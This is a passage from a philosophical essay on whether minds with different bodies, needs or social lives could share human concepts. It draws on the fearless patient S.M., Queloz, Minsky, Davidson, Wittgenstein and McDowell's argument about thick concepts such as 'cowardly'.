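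Blaiklock thinks that understanding concepts like fear and revenge requires having had some emotions, though not always the matching one. A person who has never grieved may be able to imagine grief by drawing on other feelings, much as Hume's man can imagine a shade of blue he has never seen. A creature with no emotions could not do this. The philosophers Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni describe such a creature, which judges things good or shameful but misses the point of these judgments. Blaiklock's explanation is that valuing something means being emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it. The creature might know that people consider grief appropriate after a death, but since it has never valued anyone in this way, it could not fully see why.

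### A woman who is almost never afraid

A woman whom researchers call S.M. is surprisingly similar to Irene. She has Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition that destroyed both of her amygdalae, probably in late childhood. These structures, one deep in each half of the brain, help people react to threats.

In 2011 the neuropsychologist Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported their attempts to frighten S.M. She had said for years that she hated snakes and spiders, but in a pet shop she held a snake for several minutes and kept asking to touch more dangerous ones. In a haunted house, she led the way and startled one of the actors by poking him in the head. Frightening film clips didn't scare her, but clips meant to produce other emotions did produce them. Because S.M. has these other feelings to draw on, her case can't show what a creature without any emotions would understand.

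S.M. has a good detached understanding of fear. She can use the word correctly and describe situations that frighten people, and she said that most people would probably find the film clips scary. But in the 1990s the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found that she had great difficulty recognising fear in photographs of faces. When they asked her to draw facial expressions, she managed the other emotions but said she did not know what a frightened face would look like.

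S.M.'s difficulty recognising fear in faces came mainly from where she looked, so it is weak evidence about her concept of fear. Hume might have taken it as support for the copy principle, since she seems unable to recognise in others what she doesn't feel herself. In 2005 Adolphs and colleagues found a simpler explanation: she was not looking at people's eyes, which are unusually wide in a frightened face. When the researchers told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fear as well as other people did, but only while they kept reminding her. She can also recognise fear from the way people stand and move.

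Another result fits concept empiricism better. When Adolphs and colleagues asked S.M. to rate emotions, she judged fear and anger to be as unpleasant as other people did but much less arousing. She made the same mistake with words and short descriptions as with faces, so where she looked cannot fully explain it. She knew that fear is bad but didn't appreciate how much it stirs people up, which a person could easily miss if she had only heard about it. But someone could have told her this, so she may have lacked information as well as a felt grasp of fear.

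In 2013 Feinstein and colleagues reported an experiment in which S.M. did become afraid. She took a breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which is safe in a single breath but produces a strong feeling of suffocation. She gestured frantically at the mask, called for help, and afterwards described the feeling as panic, although the researchers had expected her not to be frightened. Twin sisters with the same kind of brain damage also panicked, but only three of the 12 comparison participants did. The researchers concluded that people can feel fear without an amygdala, at least when the threat comes from inside the body.

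S.M. recognised her panic as panic, even though she had lived most of her life without fear. Someone can have a new experience without recognising it, as Marianna did when she saw blue but could not tell that it was the colour of the sky. S.M.'s detached understanding of fear may have been enough for her to identify the feeling. But she also remembered being terrified as a child when a large dog cornered her, probably before the disease had destroyed her amygdala. She may have been recognising a feeling she had once had, which Irene could not do.

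Feeling panic also did not make S.M. and the twins react normally to the prospect of feeling it again. Before another breath of the gas, comparison participants who had panicked showed bodily signs of dread, such as a faster heartbeat. The three women did not, although they knew what was coming and had just felt how bad it was.

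## How needs and drives decide which concepts a mind forms

S.M. is almost never afraid, but she still needs a concept of danger, because dangerous things can hurt her. A being that nothing could hurt would not need it. Such a being might be clever enough to form the concept but never do so, just as people could name every shape a puddle can take but don't.

Queloz (2025), in *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, gives a detailed account of how concepts depend on needs. He says people need a concept when using it serves something they care about better than the alternatives would. This is more like needing an umbrella than needing water or sleep, because one can always ask what a concept is for, whereas a creature needs water or sleep simply because of the kind of creature it is.

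The concepts a being needs depend on its abilities and circumstances as well as on what it cares about. Two animals that both want food need different concepts if only one can follow a faint smell, or if food is plentiful where one lives and scarce where the other does.

Queloz illustrates this with a very simple creature, adapted mainly from the philosopher Edward Craig. The creature only wants to eat. It can't move from its spot, but it can seize prey that comes close, using some energy. It needs to react reliably to prey within reach, but it doesn't need a concept of food to do so, because it can respond to the whole situation without distinguishing the prey from its own hunger or reach. If the same creature could roam, it would benefit from telling food that is here now from food that will be here soon. It would also die quickly if it couldn't tell food it can get to from food it can't.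 It would then have a use for separating what is out there from what it wants and what it can do. The drive to eat is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the ability to move.

The concept of a cause also depends on what a being can do. People need it because they want to change things, can intervene, and live in a world where interventions have fairly regular effects. Queloz repeats Michael Dummett's example of intelligent trees, which can only watch and so would have no use for the concept. A tree could predict storms from a falling barometer without caring whether the barometer causes them. A person who tried to prevent a storm by holding the needle still would soon learn that it doesn't. A curious tree might still want to know what causes storms, but the example leaves out curiosity.

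Some concepts would be useless if certain facts were different. Nobody would need the concept of health if bodies never changed, or the concept of weight if objects grew heavier and lighter at random. Elizabeth Anscombe observed that the concept of intention would be pointless if people took no interest in one another's reasons for acting.

Needing a concept does not guarantee having it. Queloz quotes Jeremy Bentham's remark that "want is not supply—hunger is not bread". Swartz (2001) points out in *Beyond Experience* that generations of mathematicians did arithmetic before a symbol for zero came into wide use.

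A being can also understand a concept it doesn't need. Queloz holds that the facts that make a concept useful need not be part of the concept's content. He imagines future people who live on vitamin pills and dig up a can opener. They could reasonably infer that whoever made it kept food in cans. A being whose body never changed could similarly work out why people talk about health. It would have a detached understanding of health, but the concept would not be directly meaningful to it. Queloz's account therefore explains more about which concepts a mind would form unprompted than about which it could learn.

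### What stands out in a situation

Hubert Dreyfus had already argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), a critique of the artificial intelligence research of the time, that human needs decide which facts are relevant in a situation. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its past races and its jockey. But nobody could list in advance every other fact that might matter, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's recent quarrel with the owner.

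Dreyfus thought people can tell what matters in a situation because their needs, bodies and habits have already organised it, so some things stand out and most go unnoticed. In his view, they don't start with neutral facts and sort through them. On an unfamiliar street, a woman notices the bakery if she is hungry and the bench if she has a blister.

Dreyfus also thought that needs differ from the goals an engineer writes into a program. People often feel restless without knowing what they need, and find out only when something satisfies them. A man who falls in love discovers a need for one particular person, which he could not have described beforehand. If Dreyfus was right, a being given a complete list of people's stated goals would still not know all their needs, because people don't know them all either.

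Needs and drives matter most to whether a being can extend a concept to new cases unaided. A visitor might know that insults hurt people and still not notice that leaving someone off a guest list is one. But people also learn to notice what other people need. A waiter who has just eaten can see which table is waiting for bread. He has been hungry before, though, so his skill doesn't show that a being without hunger could acquire it.

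### The case for convergence

In Queloz's examples, concepts depend on a creature's particular way of life. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, thought that all creatures that solve problems share some needs. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he argued that people could converse with cooperative aliens because both would think in similar ways. He admitted that his arguments were "very weak" but stated them boldly for brevity.

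Every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. Minsky thought it would need the concept of a thing to manage its space and materials, and the concept of a goal to manage its time. Suppose a scene has 50 features, each present or absent, which makes about a quadrillion possible combinations. A mind that remembered only whole scenes would almost never meet the same one twice, so it could learn nothing from experience. If it divides scenes into objects, it can recognise a part it has seen before. It also has to learn which features of a situation predict the results of its actions, and Minsky thought this is how minds arrive at the idea of a cause.

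Minsky also argues that some ideas have no near alternatives. He and his student Daniel Bobrow examined the simplest Turing machines, which are imaginary computers that read and write symbols according to a small table of rules. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their data, and most repeated the same steps for ever. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly made a string of symbols one symbol longer, which is a form of counting. Minsky concluded that any mind that develops by trying simple processes first will come across counting long before it finds an alternative.

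Arithmetic is also hard to change slightly. As a schoolboy, Minsky spent days trying to invent numbers with three signs instead of plus and minus, and failed. Leaving out a single number doesn't work either. Without 4, the sum of 2 and 2 might be 5, but then 5 is an even number and so is 7. Anyone who repairs all the consequences ends up with the ordinary numbers under new names. Making 139 equal to 145 is possible, but then 6 equals 0 and 4 plus 5 makes 3, so the system is useless for keeping track of sheep. An alien that counts would therefore probably have the same arithmetic as people.

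Minsky was more tentative about exchange. He suggested that utility, meaning how much something is worth to someone, might be a simple enough concept for people and aliens to use to arrange trades. Two beings can both gain by trading if each has more than it needs of something the other lacks. A being that lived alone or could make whatever it wanted would have no reason to trade.

The experiment with Turing machines supports a weaker conclusion than Minsky drew from it. These machines work by writing symbols in a row, so it isn't surprising that the simplest interesting thing they do is make the row longer. A different kind of simple machine might have led to a different result. A machine can also add marks forever without having the concept of number. The argument about resources is stronger because it depends on limits that any physical being would face.

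Minsky also thought his conclusion might hold only for the early stages of a mind's evolution, when a species is still concerned with survival and controlling its surroundings. He expected complicated ideas to have many possible variants. So even if he was right about number, thing and cause, his arguments give no reason to expect aliens to have a concept of cowardice.

### Alien interests and alien science

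In *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science* (1987), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher doubted that convergence would go very far even in science. He accepted that aliens would study the same world as people, but denied that they would therefore arrive at the same science, because science comes from an interaction between nature and investigators. Alien science could differ in its subjects, its concepts and how its findings are expressed. Intelligent creatures living under the ice of a frozen ocean, for example, would have good reason to study currents but no reason to study stars.

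Rescher argues in *Extraterrestrial Science* that inquirers' social make-up matters as well as their bodies, and concludes that people probably couldn't understand the science of remote aliens at all. Whiteson (2026) suggests in *Do aliens do physics?* that aliens might understand even time and causality differently, and might develop technology without any underlying theory. Whiteson and Warner ask in *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?* whether aliens would want to understand the universe, since they might have what Queloz calls the capacity for physics but lack the concern.

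Swartz takes Rescher's side on historical grounds. He thinks Newton's physics was no more inevitable than Beethoven's music, since many people worked on the same problems before Newton without seeing them as he did. He also notes that physicists produced two versions of quantum mechanics in the 1920s, using different kinds of algebra. If one civilization had invented only the first kind and another only the second, he argues, neither would recognise the other's physics. But physicists soon showed that the two versions were equivalent, so the example suggests only that two civilizations might take a long time to understand each other.

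The human body may influence even how people think about numbers. Nagel later suggested that people could share an understanding of physics with creatures whose senses were quite different, provided both were rational and could handle numbers. McGinn replies in *Concepts of the Physical World* that people think of numbers by way of their fingers, the symbols they have invented and the kinds of things they count, and that octopus mathematicians might not. But he accepts that mathematical truths are objective. An octopus that counted in eights would agree that there are infinitely many prime numbers, so it could still share the human concept of number for most purposes.

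Rescher's doubts and Minsky's hopes are largely compatible, because Minsky wrote about the simplest ideas and Rescher about developed science. Neither gives any reason to think that aliens would share human feelings. The computer scientist Michael Arbib, whom Swartz criticises for his optimism, expected any technological species to have numbers and recognise Newton's laws. But even he thought that people could give aliens only an abstract description of perceiving something, not a sense of what it feels like.

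### How foreign a set of concepts could be

Rescher's claim that alien science might be entirely incomprehensible to people conflicts with an argument by Donald Davidson. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Davidson argued that it makes no sense to suppose a being has a whole scheme of concepts, none of which people could translate.

Suppose a scientist says that some creatures' elaborate noises are a language, but that none of the noises can be translated. To count the noises as speech, she has to attribute beliefs and intentions to the creatures, which she can't do in any detail without some idea of what they are saying. If nothing they do ever gives her such an idea, she has no better reason to think they are talking than humming.

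The scientist might answer that the aliens' sentences could still be true. Davidson replied that people don't understand what it is for a sentence to be true except through translation. The German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and anyone who says so has translated it. If the scientist can't say in her own language what would make an alien sentence true, she hasn't explained what she means by calling it true.

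Davidson also considered a case in which people can translate the language of Saturn, and the Saturnians report that they can translate the language of Pluto, which people cannot translate. People would then have reason to wonder whether they had understood the Saturnian word for "translate".

Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that some people might permanently have the minds of nine-year-olds. They could never understand advanced physics, but they would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing to understand. Ordinary adults might be in the same position compared with cleverer beings. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that every concept must be within human reach, but a weaker objection to the claim about a wholly untranslatable scheme, because nine-year-olds and physicists agree about a great deal, including tables, rain and meals.

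People can describe a partial difference in beliefs or concepts precisely once they agree about nearly everything else. Davidson held that people can interpret a speaker only by assuming that most of what she believes is true, since otherwise they would have no basis for working out what she means. In his example, a friend watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl". Both boats have two masts, but the smaller one stands in a different place on each. The friend may have misjudged the mast's position, or he may use "yawl" for the boats that others call ketches. Davidson thought there is no sharp line between holding a different belief and having a different concept.

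An alien could lack jealousy, or have a concept that English has no word for, as long as it shared enough beliefs with people for them to understand one another. People might also be unable to understand parts of its science. Translation requires only a detached understanding, since a blind translator can correctly render "rouge" as "red".

### Emotion words in 2,474 languages

Human languages give some idea of how far concepts can vary among beings with the same kind of body. In *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (2019), the psychologist Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues compared words for 24 emotions in 2,474 languages from 20 language families. They looked for words that each name two emotions, assuming that speakers tend to use one word for emotions they see as similar. A Persian word, for instance, covers grief and regret, while a word in a dialect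 of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, covers grief and anxiety.

For each language family, the researchers built a network that linked two emotions more strongly if more languages used the same word for both. They then compared how emotions clustered in the different networks. The clusters varied widely, more so than those for colour words. Some Austronesian languages, for example, have a single word for pity and love. Geographically closer families had more similar networks, which suggests that trade, migration or common ancestry affected the words.

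Across the language families, how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is and how much it stirs up the body best predicted which emotions were grouped together. Jackson and colleagues suggest that this shared pattern comes from human biology. If so, having similar bodies leads people to make the same rough distinctions between good and bad, calm and agitated, while culture plays a large part in the finer distinctions.

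People can use one word for two distinct concepts. English speakers use "funny" for both amusing and odd, but they rarely confuse the two meanings. The researchers also started from a list of emotions with English names, so they could have missed emotions that English doesn't name. And every speaker of these languages has human parents and neighbours as well as a human body, so universal features of social life could partly explain the common pattern.

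If people with the same nerves and glands group grief with regret in one place and with anxiety in another, we could not predict an alien's emotional concepts from its biology alone. A being that found nothing pleasant or unpleasant would lack even that distinction, which the language families share.

### A being that can copy itself

Suppose a rational being lives on a barren moon and runs on sunlight that never fails. It does not eat or age, and it has no young and no mate. It can make a copy of itself, which starts with all its memories and then lives independently. It has arms, and it wants to map the caves under the moon's surface. The example includes this goal because, on Queloz's account, a being that wanted nothing would need no concepts.

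The being would form the concept of number without help, because it has to know how many copies it has sent into the caves and how many have come back. It might count in a base other than ten, but it would find the same prime numbers.

The being would almost certainly form the concept of a tool too. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Wolfram describes technology as taking what exists in the world and applying it to human purposes. The being has its own purposes, and it could use a loose rod to reach into cracks that its arms can't. If it could grow a longer arm whenever it liked, it would have less reason to distinguish a tool from a limb. Its purposes would also limit which human tools it recognised, so it might need someone to explain what a pillow is for, even though it would see the use of a drill at once.

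The being is less certain to form the concept of a promise. Just after copying, the being and its copy want the same things and can predict each other very well, so neither gains much by asking the other for a promise. After a year in different caves, they may want different things. If one lowers the other down a shaft on a rope, the one below needs to know that its partner will still be there that evening. The being would then have a use for something like promising, and might well invent it. Unlike people, it would also have to decide whether a promise made before copying binds the original, the copy or both.

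A being whose energy never ran low would not form the concept of hunger, because it would have no use even for the idea of running low. It could learn to apply the concept to people without feeling hunger or the urge to eat. If a being lived on sunlight, and became distressed and searched for more when the light failed, it would have a state much closer to hunger, though it would not know how an empty stomach feels.

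People have a use for inheritance because they own things, die, and leave others behind. The being doesn't age, but a falling rock could still crush it, so it might form some idea of what should happen to a destroyed copy's equipment. More often, it would have to decide how to divide its belongings when it copies itself, since both resulting beings would remember having owned them. It might therefore find human divorce law easier to understand than a will. It could still learn to apply the concept of inheritance well, because people have written down most of the rules, but it would find it harder to understand why two sisters stopped speaking to each other after a dispute over their grandmother's clock.

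Jealousy usually involves three parties, one of whom fears losing another's affection to a rival. The being has no mate and never had to share a parent's attention, so it lacks the most common human occasions for jealousy. But if it were attached to a particular companion and wanted to matter to that companion more than anyone else did, its own copy would be a strong rival, with the same charm and the same memories of the friendship. The being might then form the concept of jealousy without learning it from people. If it didn't mind whether the companion preferred it or the copy, it would have to learn about jealousy from people. It could learn that husbands sometimes resent their wives' dinners with colleagues, but it might not be able to work out for itself which dinners they would resent.

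## Concepts that depend on a shared social life

People could explain jealousy to the being on the barren moon, and it would then know that some husbands resent their wives' dinners with colleagues, but it might still find the husbands baffling. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that people could find other people baffling in this way, as well as animals. His best-known remark on the subject, in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), is that if a lion could talk, we would not be able to understand it.

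### The lion and the strange country

Many readers have taken this as a claim about lions. In *Understanding the Lion for Real*, Sandis (2025) quotes a critic who thought Wittgenstein might have changed his mind if he had "gotten off his couch and actually watched animals". Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, two of Wittgenstein's leading interpreters, took him to mean that a lion's life is too unlike a human's for any noise it made to count as speech.

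Schroeder (2018), in *God, Lions, and Englishwomen*, thinks such readings mistakenly take Wittgenstein's sentence out of context. In one of Wittgenstein's manuscripts, the next remark is that even if someone expressed everything "within him", we would not necessarily understand him. Schroeder concludes that Wittgenstein was attacking the idea that understanding someone means seeing what is going on in his mind. A male lion that takes over a pride may kill the cubs his predecessor fathered. Anyone who found this strange would find it just as strange if the lion had announced it beforehand.

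A better-informed lion could add that the mothers will mate with him sooner once their cubs are dead. People could then see the killing as a means to an end, but most still could not imagine doing it themselves.

Wittgenstein made a similar point about people. He wrote that "we can't find our feet with" the inhabitants of a country with entirely strange traditions, though we may have mastered their language. He added that we don't fail to understand them because we don't know what they are saying to themselves.

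Schroeder distinguishes three senses of understanding someone. The first is being able to predict what he will do, and the second is seeing that it is reasonable given his aims. In a Monty Python sketch, a bed salesman puts a bag over his head whenever anyone says "mattress". The customers could learn to predict this perfectly and still not understand him. The third sense is being able to follow someone, that is, to imagine doing the same oneself. A man may know that his neighbour meant a bawdy remark as a joke, and see nothing unreasonable in making jokes, but wonder how anybody could find that one funny.

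Wittgenstein was more hopeful about understanding foreign concepts than about understanding foreign people. He suggested that anyone who believed certain concepts were absolutely the correct ones should imagine that some very general facts of nature were different. Concepts unlike the usual ones would then become intelligible. He did not mean this as a hypothesis about which facts produce which concepts. In one of his examples, stones and plants have patches that cause pain when people touch them. People in that world might understandably talk about a pain patch on a leaf as they now talk about a red patch.

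The same method ought to work in the other direction. A visitor whose species had no concept of blame could imagine living among creatures that hurt one another, remembered it, and had to keep living together. Human talk of blame might then begin to make sense to it.

### Sharing a way of life or knowing one

Wittgenstein used the phrase "form of life" for, roughly, the shared activities and reactions that a language belongs to. He thought people have to accept certain facts about how they live, for example that they punish some actions, give orders and take an interest in one another's feelings. Hacker points out that the phrase occurs only three times in the *Investigations*, so readers have had to work out for themselves how much of a form of life someone must share to understand the people who live it.

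On the stronger reading, understanding people requires living as they do, or at least reacting as they do. Schroeder's third kind of understanding requires "a sufficient affinity in one's tastes and attitudes". A visitor that never got angry at an insult could not understand people in this sense, however long it lived among them.

On the weaker reading, knowing a way of life well is enough. Sandis (2015), in *If Some People Looked Like Elephants and Others Like Cats*, argues that Wittgenstein saw no metaphysical barrier to understanding others and was troubled instead by psychological barriers, which people can sometimes overcome by immersing themselves in a foreign way of life. Sandis adds that understanding comes in degrees, and that one person can understand someone else fully in one respect and not at all in another.

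The philosopher Peter Winch, who applied Wittgenstein's ideas to the study of society, is often taken to have defended the stronger reading. According to Sharrock (2009), in *Perennial arguments about intelligibility and rationality*, Winch never held that only a society's own members can understand it. His example was the Azande, an African people who consult an oracle to find out whether someone has bewitched them. The anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard, who studied them, asked why such intelligent people failed to notice that the magic didn't work. He concluded that some of their beliefs explained away its failures and so protected the rest. Winch thought Evans-Pritchard had created this puzzle himself by comparing magic with science. The Azande do not treat the oracle's answers as hypotheses to test. Sharrock considers prayers and wedding rings closer comparisons to Azande magic than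 laboratory experiments.

Someone who has worn a wedding ring knows what it is to treat an object as more than a piece of metal, so she can compare Zande magic with something in her own life. A visitor from another planet might know the Azande just as well from Evans-Pritchard's book but have no similar experience to draw on. Familiarity with a practice may therefore be enough for human beings to understand it only because they already share so much with one another.

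The stronger reading is more plausible as a claim about understanding people than as a claim about sharing concepts. Wittgenstein's traveller has mastered the language, so by most standards she has the concepts its words express. Wittgenstein also found it hard to understand people he knew well. In 1949 he wrote to the economist Piero Sraffa, with whom he had talked for years, that some people cannot make themselves understood to each other because of "the differences of their whole lives". If sharing concepts required sharing a way of life in this demanding sense, Wittgenstein and Sraffa would have had different concepts of money and rain.

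### Autistic and non-autistic people

Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued in *On the ontological status of autism* (2012) that when autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, the failure goes both ways. He called this the "double empathy problem". Non-autistic people also misread autistic people, and they get less practice at understanding them, because autistic people have to learn how the majority behaves to get by. Clinicians have tended to look for the cause of these misunderstandings in the autistic person, because they define autism partly by difficulties with social communication.

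If Milton is right, autistic people should communicate better with one another than with non-autistic people. Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested this in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (2020). They arranged 72 adults in nine chains of eight, of which three were entirely autistic, three entirely non-autistic, and three mixed. A researcher told a story to the first person in each chain, who told it to the second, and so on to the end. The autistic chains kept about as much of the story as the non-autistic ones, while the mixed chains lost details faster. People in the mixed chains also reported less rapport with their partners.

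The earlier study had only three chains of each kind, so a few forgetful people could have affected the result. In 2025 Crompton and colleagues published *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, a larger study with 311 participants. This time the mixed chains passed on as much information as the others. Participants still tended to report better rapport with people of their own group.

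The larger study counts against the claim that a mismatch between speaker and listener makes people lose information, at least in this task. But both studies found that autistic people pass on information to one another as well as non-autistic people do, which supports Milton's objection to attributing the whole difficulty to the autistic person. The difference in rapport fits Schroeder's distinction, since people can follow what someone tells them without feeling at ease with that person.

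Retelling a story is a limited test of whether people share concepts. A participant can repeat that a character ran away without deciding whether he was a coward. Unlike a visitor from another planet, the autistic participants had also grown up among mostly non-autistic people and heard them call one another brave, rude and selfish.

### Cowardly and chaste

In 1985 the philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" for concepts such as cowardly and chaste, which both describe and evaluate. Someone who calls a man cowardly condemns him and also says that he shrank from some danger or difficulty. Someone who calls a woman chaste describes her as sexually restrained and normally praises her for it. Concepts like good, bad, right and wrong are "thin" because they evaluate without describing much. If a man is called bad, listeners learn almost nothing about what he did.

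Williams said that thick concepts are guided by the world and also guide action. For example, whether a soldier was cowardly depends on what he did and why. If he was cowardly, his comrades have a reason not to rely on him, and he has a reason to be ashamed.

The concepts of cowardice and chastity depend on social life to different degrees. Any group whose members face danger together has some use for a concept like cowardice, but chastity matters only to people who care about sexual restraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* notes that many people who reject the sexual morality behind "chaste" and "lewd" object to the words themselves. These people must understand the words to be able to say what they object to. Philosophers disagree about whether this shows that praise is only something speakers usually convey by "chaste", rather than part of the word's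 meaning.

### McDowell's outsider

In 1981, John McDowell published an influential argument about such concepts in response to non-cognitivists, who hold that moral judgments mainly express attitudes rather than beliefs about the world. Many of them thought that a thick concept is a neutral description with an attitude added. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* gives an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who imagined a tribe called the Kumi. They call an act "gopa" if it involves killing an outsider in the face of danger, and they glory in such acts. An anthropologist appalled by this could still identify every gopa act by checking whether the victim was an outsider and whether the killer had been in danger.

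McDowell denied that value concepts work like this. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a thick concept consists of a neutral description that picks out exactly the right cases, plus an attitude towards them, an outsider could learn which cases it covers without understanding the attitude.
2. An outsider could not learn this, because nobody can anticipate how insiders will apply the concept to new cases without understanding why they admire or condemn the things it covers.
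3. Therefore, a thick concept does not consist of such a description plus an attitude.

The first premise is hard to deny. If the description picks out the right cases by itself, an outsider need only learn the description.

Philosophers usually support the second premise with a claim they call shapelessness, which holds that the things a thick concept covers may share no pattern that anyone could recognise without the evaluative outlook. A sentry who deserts his post may be cowardly, and so may a man who breaks off an engagement by text message or a committee member who votes with the majority against her own judgment. Avoiding something unpleasant out of fear does not distinguish these people as cowards, because someone who runs out of a burning house does the same and nobody calls her a coward. The coward avoids something he ought to have faced, and deciding what he ought to have faced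 requires a value judgment.

Croom makes a similar point about courage. If courage consisted of strength and determination in the face of conflict, a man who slaps every crying baby in a hospital until it stops, so that he can read in peace, would be courageous. One could require the determination to be appropriate, but that would add an evaluation to what was supposed to be a neutral description.

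McDowell also relied on Wittgenstein's discussion of following a rule. Suppose a child has correctly added many pairs of numbers, all below 57. Her answers fit ordinary addition, but they fit equally well with a rule that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Croom concludes that people continue in the same way because of their training and shared reactions, rather than because each has grasped a rule that settles every case in advance. Many different rules would likewise fit an outsider's list of 200 cowardly acts, and the outsider would lack the reactions that make one rule seem obvious to insiders.

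This second line of support does not show that values are especially hard for an outsider to grasp. It applies equally to addition, and an alien that counted would probably add as people do. McDowell's only reason to think that an outsider would have more trouble with cowardice than with addition is shapelessness.

### What an outsider could get right

An outsider could still tell that a thick concept does not apply to most things, because its descriptive part rules them out. An act cannot be selfish unless the agent gives herself some priority over others, and it cannot be cowardly unless there was something to be afraid of. For some concepts, the description may be almost enough to settle whether they apply. Philippa Foot thought that anyone who grants that a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect must also grant that it is rude. But an outsider may need help to apply even this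 description, because it takes some knowledge of a community to tell what its members will find disrespectful.

There might also be a neutral pattern that nobody has noticed. People could identify water long before anyone knew that it was H2O, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that cowardly acts could have something in common that is not part of what "cowardly" means. No one has found such a pattern for any major thick concept, which is some evidence that none exists, but weaker evidence that a mind able to compare millions of cases at once would fail to find one.

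An outsider could also study the insiders instead of the acts, learning which stories make them curl their lips, which excuses they accept and how much danger they expect a parent or a soldier to face. It could then predict what they would call cowardly without finding anything cowardly itself. McDowell's argument gives no reason to doubt that such predictions could be very accurate, because they rely on a pattern in people's reactions, which can exist even if the acts themselves have no neutral pattern.

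Defenders of McDowell can reply that predicting a verdict is different from making one. The British army shot some soldiers for cowardice during the First World War, and Parliament pardoned them in 2006, partly because some had probably been suffering from shell shock. A visitor in 1916 might have predicted the courts martial's verdicts perfectly. But to see that a verdict was wrong, it would have had to ask whether a man in that condition deserved contempt, which it could not have settled by studying earlier verdicts. It might even have predicted that people would change their minds 90 years later without having any reason of its own to change its mind.

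People also argue about hard cases, such as whether it is cowardly to kill an enemy by remote control from another continent. A visitor could report that 60% of people say no. Someone who has mastered the concept can join the argument, for example by pointing out that a surgeon who operates by remote control isn't a coward for avoiding infection. The visitor could learn to produce such comparisons too, by observing which ones persuade people. It would then have a very full detached understanding, and would differ from someone who has mastered the concept only in having no view about which comparisons ought to persuade people.

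McDowell's conclusion is also narrower than it first appears. A thick concept might still have separate parts if the evaluative part helps to determine which cases the concept covers. "Cowardly" might mean something like "bad for shrinking from danger", and an outsider would then have to know which ways of shrinking from danger are bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* points out that an outsider who failed to learn this concept would have to be very strange, unable even to imagine the point of calling anything morally good. Human outsiders are almost never like that, but a rational being from another planet could be.

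### Understanding a concept without living by it

McDowell's outsider cannot predict how insiders would apply their concept to new cases because he stays outside their outlook. Williams accepted this argument but thought that someone could understand an outlook from the inside without adopting it. An anthropologist studying a community that prizes chastity must "grasp imaginatively" what its members see in it. She can then tell which new cases they would count as unchaste, without changing how she lives herself.

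Queloz distinguishes between engaged and disengaged use of a concept. People who use a concept in an engaged way live by it and treat the reasons it gives them as reasons to act. A disengaged user understands those reasons but does not act on them. His example, taken from the philosopher Adrian Moore, is the Jewish concept of Shabbat. A woman who is not Jewish might learn what counts as work on Shabbat and come to see why a family would look forward to a day without it. She would then be a competent user of the concept, even though she still shopped on Saturdays.

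A disengaged user has to avoid two opposite mistakes. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz warned against writing an account of witchcraft as either a witch or a geometer would. The witch could not step back from her beliefs, and the geometer, whom McDowell's outsider resembles, would miss what it is like to live with them.

People can also stop living by a concept and still understand it. Williams was less sure. He imagined a "hypertraditional" society, whose members use thick concepts all the time and never ask whether their way of life is good. He thought that if they started to ask, they might lose their old concepts and whatever they had known through them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that they could keep a concept after it had lost its old value for them. For instance, a man who has left a strict church may no longer care whether anyone is chaste, but he could still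 tell at a glance what his mother would think of his sister's dress. On Queloz's account, he has moved from engaged to disengaged use, and he would lose the concept only if he could no longer think with it at all.

Disengaged use falls between detached and substantial understanding. The anthropologist can extend the concept to new cases unaided, which a detached understanding doesn't guarantee, but chastity doesn't guide her own conduct. Most educated people understand many human concepts this way, including heresy and knightly honour. A being with a different body that understood "chaste" this way would understand it as well as a secular historian does.

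### Whether the observer needs values of his own

Williams's anthropologist does not share the community's view of sex, but she has probably admired someone's self-control, kept a promise when it was inconvenient, and felt that some things were too private to share. She can use the values behind these experiences to imagine why people care about chastity.

Queloz compares the disengaged user's sympathy to the extra strings of a sitar, which nobody plucks but which vibrate when the main strings sound. The comparison suggests that an observer needs some capacity to respond, since a sitar without the extra strings would not resonate. In discussing how people evaluate their own concepts, Queloz also holds that they can step back from one concept, or from a connected group, but never from all of them at once, because they need the rest to judge the ones they are examining. Understanding someone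 else's values seems to depend on the observer's own values in a similar way. For example, an atheist who wants to know what is so bad about blasphemy can start from how she would feel if a stranger told jokes at her father's funeral.

The values need not be human ones. The being on the barren moon wants to map its caves, and its copies lower one another down shafts on ropes. Suppose one copy hears a distant rockfall, lets go of the rope and runs. If its partner survives and resents being dropped, the partner already has most of what it needs to understand "cowardly", and could probably work out why people despise a sentry who deserts. It would have much more trouble with "chaste", because nothing in its life resembles sex. Comparing chastity to keeping one cave private for a single companion would capture only the part that resembles faithfulness.

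Suppose a being pursues goals but never feels admiration, resentment, contempt or shame. If its partner let go of the rope, it would note that the partner was unreliable and choose another. It would resemble Deonna and Teroni's creature, which judges things shameful but misses the point of doing so. The being could predict people's verdicts by studying their reactions. Whether it could also become a disengaged user depends on what it takes to grasp a value imaginatively.

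If it means re-creating an attitude in imagination, a being that has never had such an attitude has nothing to re-create it from. But it might only mean reasoning from a supposition. Someone who doesn't care about chess can suppose that checkmate is the aim and work out which moves are good. The being could likewise suppose that protecting one's comrades matters more than staying alive, and within that supposition it would condemn the sentry for the right reason.

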